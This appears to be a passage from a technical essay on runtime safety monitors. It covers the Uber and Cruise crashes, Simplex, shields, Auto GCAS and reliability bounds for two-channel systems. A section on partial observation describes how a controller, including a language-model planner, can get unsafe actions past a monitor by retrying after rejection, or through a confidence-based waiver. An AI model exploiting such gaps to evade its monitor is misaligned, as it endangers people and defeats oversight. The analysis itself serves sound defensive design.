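The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent fallback, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

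### The human as the last monitor

With automatic braking suppressed and the Volvo's system off, only the operator could prevent the collision. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

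The NTSB also cites research showing that people are bad at supervising automation, especially when it rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Each car had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one operator. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

Uber changed most of these arrangements before it resumed testing in December 2018. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict a pedestrian crossing the road at any point. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also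 reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result does not show how the software would have behaved at 45 mph.

Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Such monitors can also fail. In two crashes in 2024, Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at highway speeds, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In a letter about that report, which it issued in March 2026, the NTSB lists the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues it identified. According to CNN (2026), the NTSB found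 that the driver monitoring failed to detect glances away from the road.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

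The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident for Cruise, which filed the analysis with California's Public Utilities Commission with many passages redacted (Cruise, 2024). According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024), Exponent is known for working with defendants. An academic analysis by Koopman (2024) relies mainly on the same documents, so it is not an independent check of the figures. Times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

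| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The system correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The system starts sending commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the system then registers a side collision |
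| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

During the second movement, the car reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

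### The right fallback for the wrong collision

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would often pull over out of traffic, but in other cases would stay where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another accident, but moving the car is dangerous when someone may be under it.

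To locate the impact, the system used its tracking data from just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Exponent identifies this state estimation error as the root cause of the second movement. The intermittent classification did not affect this decision, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

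A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the system looked for a stopping place further on.

A fallback chosen only for the most likely state can be wrong even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose the probability of a frontal collision is 10 per cent, and dragging someone is 100 times as harmful as blocking a lane. Pulling over then has an expected harm of 0.1 · 100 = 10, compared with 1 for staying put, so the car should stay put even though a side collision is nine times as likely. To make this comparison, the software must keep the less likely state in its belief until it has chosen a fallback.

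After the impact, the car also received evidence that could have corrected the estimate. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. A monitor for technical malfunctions finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, though it did not identify why. If the system had treated the traction control event as a reason to stop, the dragging could have ended about two seconds earlier.

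People were also monitoring the car remotely. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator could see and hear the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, could not interview either operator to confirm this.

### Which of the injuries monitoring could have prevented

No monitor in the Cruise car could have prevented the Nissan from hitting the pedestrian. It is less clear whether one could have prevented the Cruise car from hitting her too. Exponent concludes that this second collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Exponent also calculates that the car would have avoided all contact if the system had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. A system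 that braked promptly for a collision in the next lane would therefore have had time to stop.

Such a rule would probably cause few false alarms, because actual collisions in the next lane are rare. Braking whenever two predicted paths crossed would cause many more. Cruise's system predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how a collision might affect its own path. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

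Exponent judges that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Only a driver who noticed the Nissan's collision at once and reacted at the fast end of that range could have braked in time.

According to the recall report, the car "braked aggressively" before making contact. But Exponent's data show that it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before the impact, so nearly all the braking came afterwards. Earlier braking could have made the impact less severe even without preventing it, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

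The dragging was preventable, because the car had already stopped and would have stayed there if it had correctly identified a frontal collision. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and stated that, with updated collision detection software, the car would have remained stationary.

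Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If such collisions occur independently, the probability of at least one over that distance is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. The company had to spend about three weeks searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations to find the circumstances in which the fault could recur.

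California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and the company paused its driverless service nationwide two days later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, later imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports. NHTSA said two of the reports had left out the dragging. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business and its system was no longer operating on public roads, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

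## What a safety case can claim from a monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a component is too complex to verify, engineers often hope to argue that nobody has to trust it, because a simple monitor will detect problems and switch to a safe fallback in time.

This argument assumes that the designers have specified the hazard correctly, that the monitor can detect it from its observations, that it does so early enough, and that a safe action still exists at that point. In Tempe, the system detected the emergency too late for its permitted braking to prevent the collision. In San Francisco, a safe action existed, but the system estimated the pedestrian's position incorrectly.

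### Handing over to a simpler controller

Lui Sha set out the best-known version of the argument, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. In the example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. The component then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct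 whatever the fast program does.

A controller's commands rarely allow such a check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is right. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could recover from the state the command would lead to. It rejects any command that might lead to an unrecoverable state and accepts all others, including some that are mistaken but harmless.

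A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows where the boundary of the region lies. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres, but the monitor has to switch to the simple controller earlier. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, the car might travel another 2 metres and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is 43.2 metres away. If recognising the obstacle takes another half a second, the distance rises to 60 metres.

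The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers, a sophisticated one for normal use and a simpler one derived from the control laws of the 747. Sha cites it as an example of the principle, with the normal controller keeping the aircraft in states that the simpler one could stabilise. Engineers using such a design have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they assume possible.

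### Shields that block actions in advance

A shield applies the same idea to an MDP in which the controller makes the open choices. For every state and action, the designers compute the lowest probability of failure that the controller could still achieve after taking that action, assuming the worst case for any choices others make. While the system runs, the shield blocks actions for which this probability is above a limit. The landing monitor instead took the maximum over all policies because other people made the choices.

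In the icy-road example, a car on ice leaves the road at the next step with probability 1/2 if it brakes and 1/4 if it does not. With a one-step horizon and a limit of 0.3 on this probability, a shield would block braking. With a limit of 0.2, it would have to block both actions, leaving the car with no permitted action. Designers can let the shield permit the least dangerous action instead, but that does not make the action safe. A longer horizon can help, because the shield may then block an earlier action that would have led to the ice.

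The shield looks up its output by state, so it needs the current state as input. With the ambiguous sensor on the icy road, it has to estimate that state, as any other monitor does.

### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

The four premises largely hold for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverifiable component is the pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

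The hazard is easy to specify. The ground does not move, so the system can carry a digital map of it, and GPS supplies the aircraft's position. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the map, and intervenes at the last moment by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. It can act this late because its designers know how the aircraft will respond to the manoeuvre. An error in the map or the GPS position could still make the comparison wrong.

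Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, could only call for a recovery over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the system rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb.

The designers required the system to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. Non-interference ranks above collision prevention because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept pulling them up unnecessarily. The system keeps such false alarms rare by waiting until the last moment to act.

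Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is strong evidence that the system works, but it doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. A failure rate can be estimated from flight tests, in which the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If those tests were like real emergencies and independent of one another, they give 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, states on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 ground collisions.

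Preventing collisions between aircraft is harder because the other aircraft moves and its pilot makes choices. AFRL has also developed a system for this and successfully flight-tested it in 2017. But the system needs a fast, encrypted data link to locate other aircraft, and AFRL reported that no suitable link was available for operational use. Without one, the monitor could not reliably observe the hazard, even though a safe manoeuvre existed.

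The US Navy's Super Hornets already have a system that warns the pilot about terrain, but an unconscious pilot can't act on a warning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes the Navy's view that automatic recovery could have prevented "multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. In 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing the automatic system.

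### When the two probabilities can be multiplied

A safety case often has to quantify risk. Suppose the main channel, the component that normally does the job, fails on one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act to stay safe). How much does a monitor reduce the risk?

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows what a safety case can claim from a monitor so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail to act when it should, however long it is in use. The work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two channels could shut down the reactor. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary channel was hard-wired and far simpler, so one might at least claim that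 it probably had no design faults.

Write p_A for the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand and p_B for the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the monitor is perfect, the system does not fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the main channel does. The system can then fail only if the main channel fails and the monitor is imperfect, which gives

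P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B at most 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million demands.

The multiplication is valid because whether the monitor is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Someone who learned that the monitor was imperfect would therefore have no reason to think the main channel more likely to fail on the next demand.

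This reasoning assumes the two probabilities are known, but an assessor has to estimate them. The estimates may be linked, because a failure of the main channel in testing could suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, so the bound becomes approximately C + p_A · p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors apply to such claims. The bound in the example is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the product alone, and even a much better monitor could not reduce it below 10⁻⁵.

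Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed an alternative that avoids this floor by adding up the assessor's doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

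### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the second channel is also complex and each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail on the same demand, but this assumes that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption in 1986 on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

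Programs written separately can fail together because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on 10 per cent of the hard demands and on no others. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, so the system fails on one demand in 10,000. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one program, but a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates.

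A statistical or neural monitor is a channel of this kind. A conformal monitor that aims to catch 90 per cent of dangerous cases is certain to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and a safety case can claim no credit for the monitor under Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The monitor's miss rate cannot replace p_B, because the monitor may miss the same cases in which the main channel fails. For example, the guard for TaxiNet receives the same image as the network it checks, so a misleading image may cause both to fail.

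The multiplication is valid if the second factor is the probability that the monitor misses a danger given that the main channel has failed. If this is 1 per cent, a main channel that fails on one demand in 10,000 gives a system that fails on one in a million. But engineers have to measure this probability on failures of the main channel. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 1 per cent, they need 299 such failures, all caught by the monitor. At one failure per 10,000 demands, collecting them takes about 3 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly. Simulation can produce failures faster, but they are useful only if they resemble the ones that occur in use.

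### How much testing a small failure rate takes

If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this probability must be at most 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ. The same calculation works for failures per demand, with T as the number of demands.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
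|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 demands | 299 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a million demands | about 3 million demands |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

The last row is the usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 10,000 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low, with or without redundant software, and that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant versions fail independently at these rates.

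A possibly perfect monitor is appealing because testing can support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ for the main channel, and the evidence for the monitor can come from a proof and a review of a small program. But Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that assessors have no experience in estimating the probability that a monitor is imperfect. The value of 10⁻² for that probability is a judgement that no feasible amount of testing could confirm directly.

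### A perfect monitor of the wrong property

A monitor can work exactly as specified and still make things worse. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data from one of the aircraft's electronic systems were physically plausible, and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a fault. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a time during the recovery.

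Littlewood and Rushby use this case to separate the monitor's program from the property it checks. The program may be perfect, but the property is a model of an event in the outside world and matches that event better on some occasions than on others. The property therefore has a reliability, as a complex channel does. The automaton for the icy road has the same limitation, since a car can leave the road on a low-risk trace.

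Attempts to prevent false alarms can also disable a monitor. In 2005, an Airbus A340 over Europe ran out of fuel in the tanks feeding two of its engines, although other tanks held plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring claims from the safety case itself, such as how the fuel should be distributed among the tanks. An alarm based on distribution would have come much earlier, and a false alarm would only have sent the pilots to a checklist.

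The calculation must count false alarms separately because they can occur at any time, whereas missed alarms matter only when the main channel fails. If a false alarm is dangerous, the monitor's probability of imperfection with respect to false alarms must also be very low. Littlewood and Rushby give 10⁻⁶ as an example, although testing the monitor for false alarms can relax this requirement to about 10⁻³.

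### Certifying a handover when the state is hidden

The original form of Simplex assumes that the monitor has access to the state. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask what a monitor can guarantee without that access when the controller may be any program, even one that tries to get unsafe actions accepted.

In a common design, a monitor tests each proposed action separately, and the controller proposes another whenever one is rejected. This design fails because repeated attempts make it more likely that the monitor will accept an unsafe action. For example, a monitor might wrongly accept an unsafe action with probability 5 per cent. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, within ten attempts and 92 per cent within fifty.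 The controller need not be malicious, since many planners based on language models try again after a rejection.

The remedy is for the monitor to decide on the whole set of permitted actions before seeing any proposal, so that a controller gains nothing by trying again. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case controller can then get an unsafe action accepted with exactly the probability that the set contains one.

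To find this set, the monitor keeps a list of all the states that the observations have not ruled out, and permits only the actions that are safe in every one of them. An action counts as safe here only if the fallback will still work afterwards. If no action qualifies, the monitor hands over to the fallback. Suppose the true state stays on the list throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the designers' proof about the fallback and the safe actions fails with probability at most η. Then

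P(accident) ≤ Γ + η

for every controller. With Γ = 0.1 per cent and η = 0.01 per cent, the limit is 0.11 per cent per run. The engineers can retrain or replace the controller without changing this part of the safety case, as long as it has no way around the monitor. A rule that waived the check whenever the controller reported high confidence would be such a way.

The condition on Γ is hard to meet. If the state consists of 13 independent quantities and each has a 95 per cent interval, all 13 intervals are correct at once only 51 per cent of the time. Calibrating the intervals by conformal prediction on one controller's runs is also not enough by itself, because another controller may take the system into situations that did not occur in those runs.

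Wan and colleagues also prove that every such monitor is subject to the same kind of limit as one that has to tell a faulty system from a sound one. Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the probability that the monitor permits it where it is unsafe, β the probability that it refuses it where it is safe, and δ the total variation distance between the observations in the two situations. Then

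α + β + δ ≥ 1.

For the robot with the opaque bottle, α is the rate of pouring from a full bottle and β is the rate of refusing to pour from an empty one. With the touch sensor, α was 0.14 and β was 0.40. With the camera alone, α was also 0.14, but β was 0.82. If these rates are accurate, δ was at least 0.46 with the touch sensor but could have been as low as 0.04 with the camera. If it was that low, no monitor using only the camera could have permitted pouring from an empty bottle much more often without also permitting more spills.

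Designers can sometimes avoid the limit by finding an action that is acceptable in both situations, such as staying put after the collision in San Francisco.

These results are theoretical, and Wan and colleagues assume the hardest parts of the work are already done, namely computing which actions are safe in each state and proving that the fallback works.

### What standards ask for

Aviation guidelines already give credit for this kind of design. Littlewood and Rushby report that a system can reach Level A, the most demanding software level, with a main channel developed only to Level C if its monitor meets Level A. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, describes a similar arrangement in which a monitor switches from the complex function to a recovery function that engineers can assure by conventional means.

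In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of learned components to monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within the limits for which they have established the component's performance. This is closer to the novelty detection tried on neural networks than to accident prediction. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including measures taken during operation. UL 4600 calls for a complete safety case for autonomous products. It does not prescribe a monitor or miss rate, so developers have to justify their own choice.

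### How much to rely on a monitor

The best argument for relying on monitors is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can verify a large neural network in every situation, and testing cannot show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A monitor also protects against faults the designers did not foresee, as long as those faults lead to a hazard they did foresee. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that vehicles and robots using large neural models have a Simplex layer, with a verified controller ready to take over, rather than trusting the neural model itself.

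The main objection is that a verified switch may still depend on unverified perception. Auto GCAS can compare a GPS position with a stored map, but a car needs to recognise pedestrians, and the only component that can do so may be another neural network. A verified switch that relies on that network's output is subject to its errors. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the shared sensors and perception add their own failure rate, which the monitor cannot reduce. An independent sensor helps more here than a better proof of the switch.

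A system may also lack a fallback. A nuclear reactor can shut down and a car can often stop, but an aircraft in flight must keep flying, so if a monitor switches off a faulty component, something else must take over. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitors for parts of an aircraft that have a substitute, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution on Flight 903.

The objection is convincing against the strongest claims, but a safety case can still make more modest ones. Suppose a neural monitor catches 90 per cent of a car's dangerous failures, measured on failures like those that occur in use, and the fallback always works. The designers can then claim a tenfold reduction in the resulting accidents. If the car alone would have one such accident in 10,000 hours, the monitored car would have one in 100,000 hours, before counting any accidents that false alarms cause.
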